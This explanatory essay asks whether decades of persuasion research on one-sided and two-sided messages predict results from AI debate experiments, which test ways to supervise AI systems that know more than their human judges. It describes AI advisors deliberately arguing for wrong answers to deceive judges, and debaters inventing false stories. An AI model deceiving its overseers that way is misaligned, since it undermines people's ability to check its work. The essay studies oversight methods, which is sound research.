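# Why research on one-sided and two-sided messages may not predict how well AI debate works

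## The two kinds of research and the inference between them

Message-sidedness research compares how persuasive messages are when they give only one side of a question and when they also discuss the other. Communication researchers have run such experiments since the 1940s. In AI debate, an idea from 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which answer is right. Researchers in both fields vary how much of the other side an audience hears, so readers may use the older results to predict the newer ones. The accuracy of that prediction depends on who is speaking, what the researchers measure and where the arguments come from.

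### One claim, four presentations

For an experiment on AI debate, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) assembled 121 claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. One is that homemade cloth masks block viral and bacterial aerosols less well than surgical masks do. A reader with no laboratory might have to decide whether this claim is true.

A *one-sided message* gives only arguments for its conclusion. A one-sided leaflet favoring surgical masks might say only that their fabric traps small particles and that household cotton lets more of them through.

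A *two-sided message* also comes from one speaker and argues for the same conclusion, but it brings up the other side. The leaflet might acknowledge that a cloth mask with several layers filters better than one with a single layer. The message is *refutational* if it then answers that point, perhaps by arguing that even the layered mask falls short of the surgical one, and *nonrefutational* if it leaves the point unanswered. *Refutation* here means a speaker's answer to an objection that the same speaker has raised. To compare leaflets, an experimenter typically asks readers how far they agree with the conclusion. This is used to measure *attitude change*, which is how far readers have moved toward the conclusion, whether or not it is true.

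In a *consultancy* session, the reader becomes a *judge*, a person or weaker AI model who questions a single advisor and must decide which answer is correct. In Rahman and colleagues' study, each judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then argued, with citations, for a verdict the experimenters had assigned it, which was wrong about half the time. The judge replied with questions or criticism, and after three rounds decided again. Judges could not consult the underlying sources.

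A *debate* session keeps the judge and the three rounds, but a second copy of GPT-4o argues the opposing side. In the second round, each debater attacks what the other has just written. This is *rebuttal*, a reply to what an actual opponent has said, and leaflets contain none. The outcome is *judge accuracy*, the share of final decisions that match the known correct answer. *Debate's advantage* is judge accuracy after debate minus judge accuracy after consultancy. In this experiment it was 70.1% minus 60.0%, or about ten percentage points.

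### Why AI researchers study debate

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or rank a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward answers that people rate highly. The method needs raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019, illustrates the problem with a human example. If you hire a physicist to answer physics questions and pay them by how good the answers look to a layperson, you will get lazy and incorrect physics. An AI system that knows more than its raters is in the physicist's position. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising such systems, and research on it aims to let people give accurate feedback on work they could not have checked unaided.

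Debate is one proposed solution. In the version described in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. At the end, a human picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each agent for winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one agent says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first agent objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never has to survey everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali, because the agents, if they are good enough, pick out the one line of argument that decides the question.

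The hope for AI debate rests on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

There is also some mathematics behind the proposal. Replace the human with a program H that has limited time (polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q). Working alone, H can settle only what it can compute for itself. With one advisor, who supplies an argument x, H can settle any question for which a checkable argument exists:

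∃x H(q, x), or "there is an x that H accepts".

An opponent who may answer with any reply y changes the condition to

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or "there is an x that H accepts whatever the reply".

Each further turn adds another layer. With perfect play and enough turns, the limited judge can settle every question in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real agents do not play perfectly and real judges are not H. By this analogy, the benefit should come from the "for all y", which represents an opponent free to look for the most damaging reply. If a single speaker chooses both the argument and the objection, the argument only has to survive some reply rather than every reply, which is formally the same as having one advisor.

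In the original 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Later researchers have usually assigned one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, which lets them count how often the judge picks the correct answer.

### Why the comparison is with consultancy

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. Their judges had to answer hard questions about a short story that only the experts had read. To find out what the opponent contributes, they removed the opponent and kept as much else the same as they could. For instance, they doubled the lone consultant's length limits so that the judge could receive the same amount of argument and quotation per round in both conditions.

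The rule that the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time has two justifications. Debate always offers one correct and one incorrect answer, so the rule gives the judge the same starting odds in consultancy. It also makes consultancy a worst-case model of RLHF, in which the expert sometimes tries to deceive the rater, who has no other source of information. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is already in a situation structured like consultancy.

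Consultancy is a low bar, though, because its advisor argues for the right answer only half the time, and a chatbot that people actually use may well be right more often. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites published criticism of it as a benchmark. Two variants deal with different parts of the problem. In *open consultancy*, the advisor chooses which answer to argue for, as a deployed model would. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads arguments from two advisors on opposite sides who never see each other's arguments. Debate also shows the judge two cases but adds replies, so the difference between its results and those of double consultancy measures how much the replies matter, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates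 with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explains.

In sessions with a single advisor, *discernment* is how much more often judges end on the advocated side when it is true than when it is false. If judges side with a truthful advisor in 80 of 100 sessions and with a deceptive one in 60 of 100, discernment is 20 points. If they always sided with the advisor, discernment would be zero and accuracy across those 200 sessions would be 50%, however persuasive the advisor was.

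### The inference, and how large its first premise is

One could easily infer that judges should decide better after a debate than after listening to a single advisor. The reasoning is that two-sided messages persuade people better than one-sided messages do, and that a debate shows the judge both sides while a single advisor shows only one.

The first premise is widely repeated in roughly that form. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, a popular article about a 1999 review by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe, reports that two-sided arguments are more persuasive than their one-sided equivalents, with one proviso about how the speaker presents the opposing view. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) revisited the 107 studies, which had 20,111 participants, and found that the average difference between two-sided and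 one-sided messages was essentially zero (r = −.002). Two-sided messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them did slightly worse on average than one-sided messages, so the premise should say that any advantage belongs to two-sided messages that refute the opposing arguments.

The r in that result is a correlation, and most of the sidedness literature reports its findings in this unit. Here it measures how strongly the form of a message goes together with its success. It runs from −1 to 1. Zero means that the two forms persuaded equally well, and a positive value means that the two-sided form did better. Rosenthal (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*, working with Donald Rubin, introduced a way to picture such numbers. Imagine that equal numbers of people read each message and that half of all the readers end up persuaded. The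 success rates of the two messages are then

0.50 + r/2 and 0.50 − r/2.

For r = .08 this gives 0.54 and 0.46, so 54 of every 100 people who read the better message are persuaded, compared with 46 of every 100 who read the other. The difference is small but ordinary for this kind of research. Across 30 choices of message design, O'Keefe and Hoeken found that the median of the average effects was about .10.

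Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*, warn that the display's 50% success rate is an artificial assumption and that readers may mistake its percentages for raw data. Attitude scales also usually have no cutoff above which a reader counts as persuaded. The effect size r does not measure how persuasive either message is. If two leaflets each convinced 90 readers in 100, r would be zero even though both were very persuasive.

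The eight-point gap in this example measures something different from the ten-point advantage that Rahman and colleagues found for debate. The 54 people accepted a conclusion that may be false, whereas the 70.1% is the share of judgments that were correct.

### Three substitutions

To get from the older experiments to AI debate, the inference has to swap one thing for another in three places.

- **Speaker.** One balanced speaker, who decides which objections to mention, stands in for two opponents, each with a reason to raise what the other would rather leave out.
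- **Outcome measure.** Attitude change, which counts movement toward a false conclusion as a success, stands in for judge accuracy.
- **Origin of the arguments.** Messages that experimenters wrote in order to compare two formats stand in for arguments that an AI system produces in order to win.

The main debate papers do not rely on sidedness research. Irving and colleagues argue from complexity theory and from a small experiment in which agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a machine judge. They offer legal argument as a useful human analogy, and the psychological research they worry about concerns belief bias, people's tendency to evaluate an argument by what they already believe. Michael and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues all ran their own comparisons of debate with consultancy, and none of the 57 works in Rahman and colleagues' reference list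 is a sidedness experiment. Of the two studies from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) starts from research on collective intelligence and social cognition, and the one by Liu and colleagues borrows from competitive debating and the study of cognitive bias. Both teams collected their own human judgments.

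So the case for debate does not depend on the inference. The older literature could still be useful as outside evidence, because the direct evidence from people is limited. Michael and colleagues had 19 participants, Rahman and colleagues had 68 judges, Carro and colleagues had 507, and Liu and colleagues had 369. That is fewer than a thousand people in total, compared with 20,111 in the sidedness studies. How much weight the sidedness results deserve depends on how each substitution affects the forecast. A mismatch might make debate look better or worse than it is, or make the older results irrelevant to the question.

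## What the message-sidedness experiments did and found

### The Army experiment of 1945

In early 1945 the US Army heard that soldiers who expected the war to end soon were losing morale, and it ordered programs to impress on them how much fighting remained. The producers disagreed about whether to include opposing arguments when most of the evidence supported the Army's view. Some wanted to leave them out because mentioning them might raise new doubts. Others expected that if the programs left them out, men who already disagreed would resent the omission and spend the program rehearsing their own arguments.

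Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, of the War Department's Research Branch, tested one-sided and two-sided messages and published the results in a chapter of *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). Schramm reprinted the chapter in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1954).

The team prepared two radio talks. In both, a commentator concluded that defeating Japan would take at least two years after victory in Europe, a forecast that proved wrong when Japan surrendered in August 1945. The one-sided talk spent fifteen minutes on the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the large part of its army that US forces had not yet met, and the determination of its people. The two-sided talk presented the same material in the same way and added four minutes on American naval victories, Japan's shipping losses and its weaker industry, placing each point where it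 was relevant. In effect, the commentator granted the American advantages but argued that the war would be long anyway. This falls somewhere between a refutational and a nonrefutational message, since the commentator treated the objections as outweighed but did not answer them one by one.

The researchers hid the experiment from the soldiers. In the first week of April, men in eight training companies filled out an anonymous "War Department survey" that mixed questions about the Pacific war with unrelated ones. A week later, one randomly chosen platoon from each company heard the one-sided talk during its regular orientation hour, another heard the two-sided talk, and a third heard neither. All three then filled out a second questionnaire, supposedly about the program or orientation meetings in general. The researchers matched each man's two questionnaires by details such as date of birth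 and years of schooling. Many men had missed one of the sessions, which left 214 in each group that heard a talk and 197 in the control group.

The main question asked for a man's best guess at how long the war with Japan would last after victory in Europe. A shift of at least half a year counted as a change. For each group, the researchers took the percentage of men who moved to a longer estimate and subtracted the percentage who moved to a shorter one. They then subtracted the same figure for the control group, whose estimates could have shifted because of the week's news or because men answered inconsistently:

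net effect = (% longer − % shorter, after a talk) − (% longer − % shorter, control group).

Overall, both talks were very persuasive, and they did almost equally well. About three in four of the men had initially expected the war to last less than two years. Weighting the two opinion groups by size gives a net effect of about 40% for the one-sided talk and 42% for the two-sided talk.

The results looked different when the researchers divided the men by initial opinion and by schooling.

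| Men | One-sided talk | Two-sided talk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected a war of under two years | 36% | 48% | +12 |
| Expected two years or more | 52% | 23% | −29 |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% | −15 |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% | +14 |
| Not finished, expected a short war | 44% | 51% | +7 |
| Not finished, expected a long war | 64% | −3% | −67 |
| Finished, expected a short war | 30% | 44% | +14 |
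| Finished, expected a long war | 39% | 54% | +15 |

In the last four rows, the two-sided talk did better in three of the four groups, including high school graduates who already agreed with the commentator. The one-sided talk did better only among men who had not finished high school and already expected a long war. This makes the first four rows look like much weaker support for a rule that propagandists should give both sides to opponents and educated people, and one side to supporters and people with less schooling.

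Judging by the numbers in the chapter, only about thirty of these men heard each talk. Hovland and colleagues warned that their subgroup results were unstable, but they calculated that a gap as large as 67 points would arise by chance less than once in 100 times. The true chance is probably higher, because they compared several subgroups and assigned whole platoons to the talks, so men who heard the same talk also lived and talked together. Their explanation is still plausible. A man who already agrees, and who has never considered the case for a short war, may first learn that case from a speaker who is trying to argue against it.

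### The discounting hypothesis

The *discounting hypothesis* is the usual explanation of why a speaker would gain by bringing up the other side. Under this hypothesis, a listener who knows of an objection and notices that the speaker has ignored it concludes that the speaker is biased or badly informed, and gives less weight to everything else the speaker says. Mentioning the objection should prevent this loss of credibility.

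The soldiers' ratings of the talks did not fit this prediction. A net 61% of the men who heard the one-sided talk said it did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 54% of those who heard the two-sided talk. A net 48% and 42%, respectively, said the talk had taken all the important facts into account.

Hovland and colleagues attributed the result to both talks' failure to mention that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan. The producers left this out because they could not take a position on it. Less than a week before the men heard the talks, the Soviet Union had announced that it would not renew its pact with Japan. When asked what the program had left out, 23% of the men who heard the two-sided talk wrote in Russian help, compared with 13% of those who heard the one-sided talk.

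Among men who had expected a short war and were counting on a great deal of Russian help, 37% said that the two-sided talk gave the facts well, while 53% said so of the one-sided talk. Among men who expected a short war but were not counting on the Soviets, the figures were 61% for the two-sided talk and 56% for the one-sided talk. The two-sided talk had also seemed more complete to 347 infantrymen who heard the talks in a trial run in March, when Russian help was less prominent in the news.

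Hovland and colleagues concluded from this that a speaker who appears to cover both sides has to include every important objection the audience knows about, or the attempt may "boomerang". They thought leaving things out would do little harm to a speaker who openly argues for one side.

The boomerang was mild, though. Even among the men counting on Russian help, the two-sided talk changed more opinions than the one-sided talk (43% to 36%), although the gap was larger among the other men (52% to 36%). The men counting on Russian help thought less of the two-sided talk's coverage but were still more persuaded by it, which doesn't fit well with a theory in which persuasion depends on how fair and complete a speaker seems.

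Later researchers asked which objections a speaker needs to mention. In *The Communication*, Cohen (1964) summarizes a 1955 study by Thistlethwaite and Kamenetsky, who found more attitude change in people who had fewer and weaker discounting reactions. Mentioning opposing facts that were new to the audience reduced attitude change, but leaving out well-known ones also weakened the message. On this evidence, a persuader should mention the objections listeners already have in mind and leave out the rest.

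For a 1967 thesis on familiarity, John Weston first gave undergraduates an unfavorable attitude toward a topic and taught them arguments against a position they would hear defended a week later. The later messages varied in structure and in how familiar their arguments were. Weston also concluded that two-sided messages should avoid objections that are new to the listener, but found no effect on the speaker's credibility. The advice may therefore be sound even if the discounting hypothesis is the wrong explanation for it.

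### Holding an opinion against a later attack

The soldiers gave their opinions immediately after the talk, before anyone could rebut it. Lumsdaine and Irving Janis (1953) tested the effect of a later rebuttal. Their participants heard a one-sided or a two-sided talk claiming that the Soviet Union would be unable to produce atomic bombs for many years. A week later, half of each group heard an opposing message, which expanded on the objections in the two-sided talk and added some new material.

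Cohen reports that the one-sided and two-sided talks did equally well among people who heard no opposing message. Among people who later heard one, those who had started with the two-sided talk held on to their new opinion better.

Hovland, Janis and Harold Kelley combined this finding with the Army results into advice that became standard. Their advice was that a two-sided message works better in the long run than a one-sided message if the audience already disagrees or will hear the other side later, but less well if the audience already agrees and won't hear the other side.

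Cohen suggests another possible explanation for the result of the atomic bomb experiment. A two-sided talk makes a subject sound controversial, so its listeners may have spent the week discussing it. They might then have kept their opinions because their friends had come to share them, regardless of how well the talk had prepared the listeners.

The psychologist William McGuire developed a different explanation, *inoculation*. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it can fight off a stronger one later. Similarly, someone who meets a weak form of an objection, along with an answer to it, may be better prepared when a stronger form arrives. McGuire thought this would matter most for beliefs that people almost never hear challenged, since they are very confident of these beliefs but have had no practice defending them.

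McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested the idea on 168 students at the University of Illinois. The beliefs were health truisms, such as that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. The students thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic ability, and they underlined the most important clause in each paragraph of short passages.

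Supportive passages gave two arguments for the belief. Refutational passages raised two objections, for instance that yearly checkups would swamp medical facilities, and answered them in detail. A third kind attacked the belief, using either the objections the student had already seen answered or two new ones. Afterwards the students rated their agreement with each belief on a scale from 1 to 15. The table gives the average ratings for students who read the defense before any attack.

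| Defense | No attack | Attack with the answered objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

An attack on an undefended belief lowered agreement by two and a half points. Agreement barely fell among students who had already read answers to the objections used in the attack. When the attack used new objections, those answers did not help, and agreement fell to 9.96, about the same as with no defense. Reading the answers after the attack worked about as well as reading them before it, with agreement averaging 12.31 when the attack used the answered objections.

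The supportive passages strengthened belief most when no attack followed, but they gave little protection against an attack. A researcher who measured only immediate agreement would have recommended the less protective message.

Students who read both kinds of passage resisted new objections fairly well. This combination is closest to the two-sided talk about atomic bombs, which made a positive case and also dealt with objections. McGuire thought that refutation shows people their belief is vulnerable and so makes them want support for it, which the supportive passage then supplies.

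Two earlier studies had found that refutation alone also protected beliefs against new objections. In those studies, two days or a week passed between the defense and the attack, whereas McGuire had run everything in a single two-hour session. McGuire suggested that people need time to think of their own arguments.

McGuire also doubted that the results would carry over to controversial subjects. People who know that others disagree with them already have a reason to look for supporting arguments, so supportive messages should protect them better than they protected these students. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about most political or scientific disputes, where few listeners think their opinion is beyond challenge.

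### Pooling the studies

All of these experiments share a limitation. Hovland and colleagues had hundreds of listeners but only one pair of talks, so if one talk had been clearly more persuasive, the reason might have been something particular to those two scripts. The Social Science Research Council, which sponsored the book, made a similar point when announcing it in June 1949. It explained that researchers testing whether one medium works better than another need a sizable sample of products from each, for the same reason that they need a sample of listeners.

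Later reviewers got such a sample through *meta-analysis*, which converts the results of many experiments to a common unit, here the correlation r, and averages them.

Mike Allen (1991) pooled 26 studies with 7,547 participants in *Meta-Analysis Comparing the Persuasiveness of One-Sided and Two-Sided Messages*. Overall, two-sided messages were slightly more persuasive, with an average of r = .041. Two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average of .076, while those that didn't refute them were less persuasive, with an average of −.060.

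Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review was much larger and reached nearly the same result. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, gives the averages as .08 across 42 comparisons for refutational messages and −.05 across 65 comparisons for nonrefutational ones. The pattern therefore held when many more studies were added, although the second review is not an independent replication because both draw on the same literature.

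Allen's and O'Keefe's overall averages differ, probably mostly because their mixes of messages differ. Only 42 of O'Keefe's 107 comparisons involved refutational messages. Weighting the average effect for those 42 (.08) and for the other 65 (−.05) by the number of comparisons gives almost exactly zero, close to the −.002 that O'Keefe and Hoeken later calculated for the whole set. Allen's two averages combine to .041 only if refutational messages get about three quarters of the weight. So whether two-sided messages persuade better on average depends largely on how many experimenters chose to answer the objections they raised.

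The reviews also count against the simplest form of the discounting hypothesis. If just mentioning an objection made a speaker more credible, and credibility drove persuasion, nonrefutational messages should beat one-sided ones, but they do slightly worse. O'Keefe's explanation is that an advocate who raises an opposing argument without answering it gives the audience a reason to disagree, which any gain in credibility has to offset.

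O'Keefe's 1999 review found an exception in consumer advertising, where nonrefutational messages did not show the same loss. He suggested that people already distrust advertisements, so an advertiser who admits a fault in the product gains more credibility than other speakers would. If so, discounting is real but makes a visible difference mainly when the audience already distrusts the speaker.

### Whether the audience already agrees

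The advice from Hovland, Janis and Kelley implies that the pooled averages combine two opposite effects. Two-sided messages should be more persuasive than one-sided messages among people who disagree at the outset, and less persuasive among people who agree. Studies would then conflict because their audiences differed, and sorting the results by the audience's initial opinion should reveal a consistent pattern.

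Allen tested this and found that results did not differ between favorable and unfavorable audiences in the way the advice requires. They did differ by whether the speaker answered the objections, with a positive average in one group of studies and a negative average in the other.

The Army figures help explain how the older view could have gone wrong. Listeners' initial opinion seemed to reverse which talk worked better, but among high school graduates it made almost no difference. The two-sided talk led by 14 points among graduates who initially disagreed and by 15 among those who agreed. The reversal depended on about sixty men with less schooling, and on a talk that acknowledged the American advantages without answering each of them. Supporters may well be shaken when they first hear an objection that goes unanswered. This is a reason to answer objections, not to avoid two-sided messages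 in general.

Allen's finding does not rule out an effect of initial opinion, because a review can sort studies only by what their authors recorded, and many audiences contain both supporters and opponents. But the evidence that a speaker should present both sides to opponents and one side to supporters is much weaker than the claim's long history in textbooks suggests.

### How reliable the effect is

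An average effect is a poor guide to the result of the next comparison between two messages, so O'Keefe and Hoeken used *prediction intervals*. A 95% prediction interval gives a plausible range for the effect in a single new study of the same kind, whereas a 95% confidence interval gives one for the average effect.

For sidedness, the confidence interval runs from −.035 to .030, so the overall average is almost certainly tiny. The prediction interval runs from −.277 to .273. In Rosenthal's display, the top of that range means that 64 of every 100 people accept the two-sided message, compared with 36 of every 100 for the one-sided message, and the bottom reverses those figures. A practitioner would have no reason to be surprised by either result or anything in between.

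Of the 30 message design choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken examined, 28, including sidedness, had prediction intervals that included both positive and negative effects. Sidedness had the average effect closest to zero.

O'Keefe and Hoeken checked whether the effect becomes dependable under the right conditions by recalculating the averages for particular kinds of message and audience wherever they had at least ten results. When they specified one condition, 52 averages differed significantly from zero, but the prediction intervals for 49 of them included zero. When they specified two conditions, 72 averages differed significantly from zero, and the intervals for 69 of them included zero. O'Keefe and Hoeken accept that researchers may not yet have found the conditions that matter. They also warn that the published averages may be too high, since studies that find small effects are less likely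 to reach a reviewer.

The experiments were also, on average, too small to detect such small effects reliably. O'Keefe and Hoeken note that a researcher needs 780 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of r = .10. For an effect of .08, the same calculation gives about 1,200. The sidedness comparisons had 188 participants on average. Even if refutation had a true effect of exactly .08 everywhere, about one in seven comparisons with 188 participants would show the one-sided message ahead through sampling error alone. For any single sidedness experiment someone might cite, including the Army's, another found a difference in the opposite direction.

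### What the literature predicts

Suppose a health department is preparing the leaflet in favor of surgical masks, and its staff are deciding whether to mention the layered cloth mask. The meta-analyses give them a modest reason to mention it and answer the argument for it. In Rosenthal's display, doing so corresponds to about eight more acceptances per 100 readers than a one-sided leaflet would get. In their own town, with their own leaflets, the difference could be much larger or could favor the one-sided version.

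The staff have another reason to answer the objection if readers are likely to hear it later from someone else. The evidence that answering helps in this case comes from fewer studies, and it is strongest for beliefs that hardly anyone disputes and for attacks that use the same objection. If the staff have no good answer, they should expect to do slightly better by not mentioning the layered mask. About 52 or 53 readers in 100 would accept a leaflet that never mentioned it, compared with 47 or 48 for one that raised it without answering it.

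## What the debate and consultancy experiments did and found

Research on one-sided and two-sided messages would have to predict debate's advantage over consultancy. Researchers have measured this advantage since 2023, usually with a consultant who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In four experiments with human judges and capable debaters, it was about ten percentage points. With AI judges, weaker debaters or a consultant free to choose its side, it has ranged from more than twenty points to below zero.

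### Stories the judge could not read

In the first experiments, according to Kenton and colleagues, debates of one or two turns about a long passage did not make human judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues ran longer debates and recruited more skilled debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants were on New York University's debate team.

Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about long texts. They kept questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but that careful readers got right. The texts were science fiction stories, and the only parts of them that judges saw were short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges therefore had almost no basis for choosing an answer beforehand, and in 91% of debates they started out 45% to 55% confident in each answer.

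Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and 74% of the 96 consultancies with human consultants (p = .04). Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The comparison was not perfectly controlled because the team added consultancy partway through data collection and the pool of participants changed over time.

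When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 was a weak debater that quoted little and repeated itself. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material had already appeared, compared with 3% in debates between people. Judges of GPT-4 consultancies did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), perhaps because its lies were easy to spot. Because GPT-4 was so bad at deceiving judges, its consultancies were not the worst case that consultancy is meant to be.

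*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of stories with stronger AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo drafted 16 versions of each argument, and a scoring model kept the one it rated most persuasive. Judges saw at most 900 words in both debate and consultancy. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate and 78% after consultancy, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

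AI judges scored 76% after debate and 54% after consultancy, but this 22-point gap makes debate look better than it is. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk reviewing these results, pointed out that the AI judge believed the consultant roughly 90% of the time. A judge that credulous will score close to 50% when the consultant is wrong half the time, regardless of how well debate works, so the gap depends as much on the judge's low consultancy score as on its debate score.

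Khan and colleagues also warn that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without the quotation tool, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

### Visible evidence and an advisor who chooses

Hiding a story from the judge is an artificial way to make it weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the judge is less capable than the debaters, so they ran nine tasks with 128 questions each, using only AI judges. In three tasks, the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters could. Nothing was hidden in the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

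Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every type of task, but its advantage over a judge answering alone was less consistent. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, although giving the judge the article helped more. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro did not gain significantly. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than without one, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Michael listed these results among the gaps in the case for debate.

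Kenton and colleagues then studied open consultancy by selecting the existing sessions in which the consultant happened to defend the answer the model would have given if asked directly. This answer was correct for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions without one and 71% of the questions with images. In *open debate*, one debater likewise defended the model's own answer, and the other had to oppose it.

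On the questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. This is because a judge who always agrees with an advisor who is right 88% of the time will also be right 88% of the time. In debate, an opponent has to argue against those correct answers and will talk some judges out of them. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well under both procedures, and weaker judges did worse after debate.

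When the model had chosen a wrong answer, judges in open debate still noticed far more often than judges in open consultancy, who were about as easily convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. This matters for training, because rewarding a model whenever it convinces the judge would reinforce the mistakes the judge misses. Someone who just wants a correct answer from a mostly reliable chatbot has more reason to care about average accuracy, on which debate had no consistent lead.

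### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 as their topic because many people already have firm opinions about it, unlike the plot of an unfamiliar story. They screened 650 people on Prolific, an online recruitment service, and selected 34 with mainstream views about the disease and 34 skeptics. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. Removing poor-quality sessions left 448 debates and 448 consultancies, which took about eleven minutes each.

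| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% | 4.7 |

The overall advantage is unlikely to be chance (p < .01), though 896 sessions from 68 people carry less information than 896 separate people would. The advantage was also significant for mainstream judges, but not for skeptics (p = .2). One caption in the paper gives p < .01 for the skeptics too, but this must be an error, since a gap of 4.7 points between two sets of about 220 sessions could easily arise by chance.

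Debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant for judges with mainstream views and not for skeptics, but that alone does not show that the advantage differed between the groups. Rahman and colleagues tested the difference directly and found an odds ratio of 1.55 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = .13), where 1 would mean that the advantage was the same for both groups, so the two may well benefit equally. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in each group. The observed difference in its advantage comes entirely from consultancy, after which mainstream judges were 7.5 points less accurate than before and skeptics were 5 points more accurate.

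The estimated advantage of debate was smaller for skeptics, who reject the scientific consensus, than for mainstream judges. The 1950s advice about opposed audiences might suggest the opposite if applied to debate, but the estimates are too uncertain to refute that idea. The two groups are also a poor match for supporters and opponents, because the Army's radio talk had one conclusion that a soldier could disagree with, whereas a debate presents two. And the skeptics were nearly as good as the mainstream judges at assessing the individual claims before hearing any arguments.

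A judge who starts out wrong about a particular claim is a closer equivalent to an opposed listener. Rahman and colleagues' percentages can be turned back into counts of such judges:

| Judge's first answer | Ended right after debate | Ended right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Right | 240 of 283 (85%) | 190 of 275 (69%) |

Judges who began with the wrong answer corrected it equally often in debate and consultancy. Debate's whole advantage came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it. Rahman and colleagues found much the same thing when they grouped judges by initial confidence. At every confidence level, debate led fewer judges to abandon a correct answer but did not significantly change how many gave up a wrong one. If anything, this is the reverse of the old advice, because the people who gained from hearing a second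 side already held the correct view. In consultancy, about half of them heard only an advisor arguing against that view.

Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who said "50%" every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

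The team also ran the experiment with AI judges. After debate, GPT-4o (69.8%) and the small model Qwen2.5-7B (70.7%) were about as accurate as people. Debate's advantage for Qwen was 19 points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to as high as 78.5% when its prompt included the demographic profile and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human judges.

### Unfamiliar science

By contrast, Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people have weakly held beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research into such flights and then gave up on them as not viable. No outside experts checked the statements.

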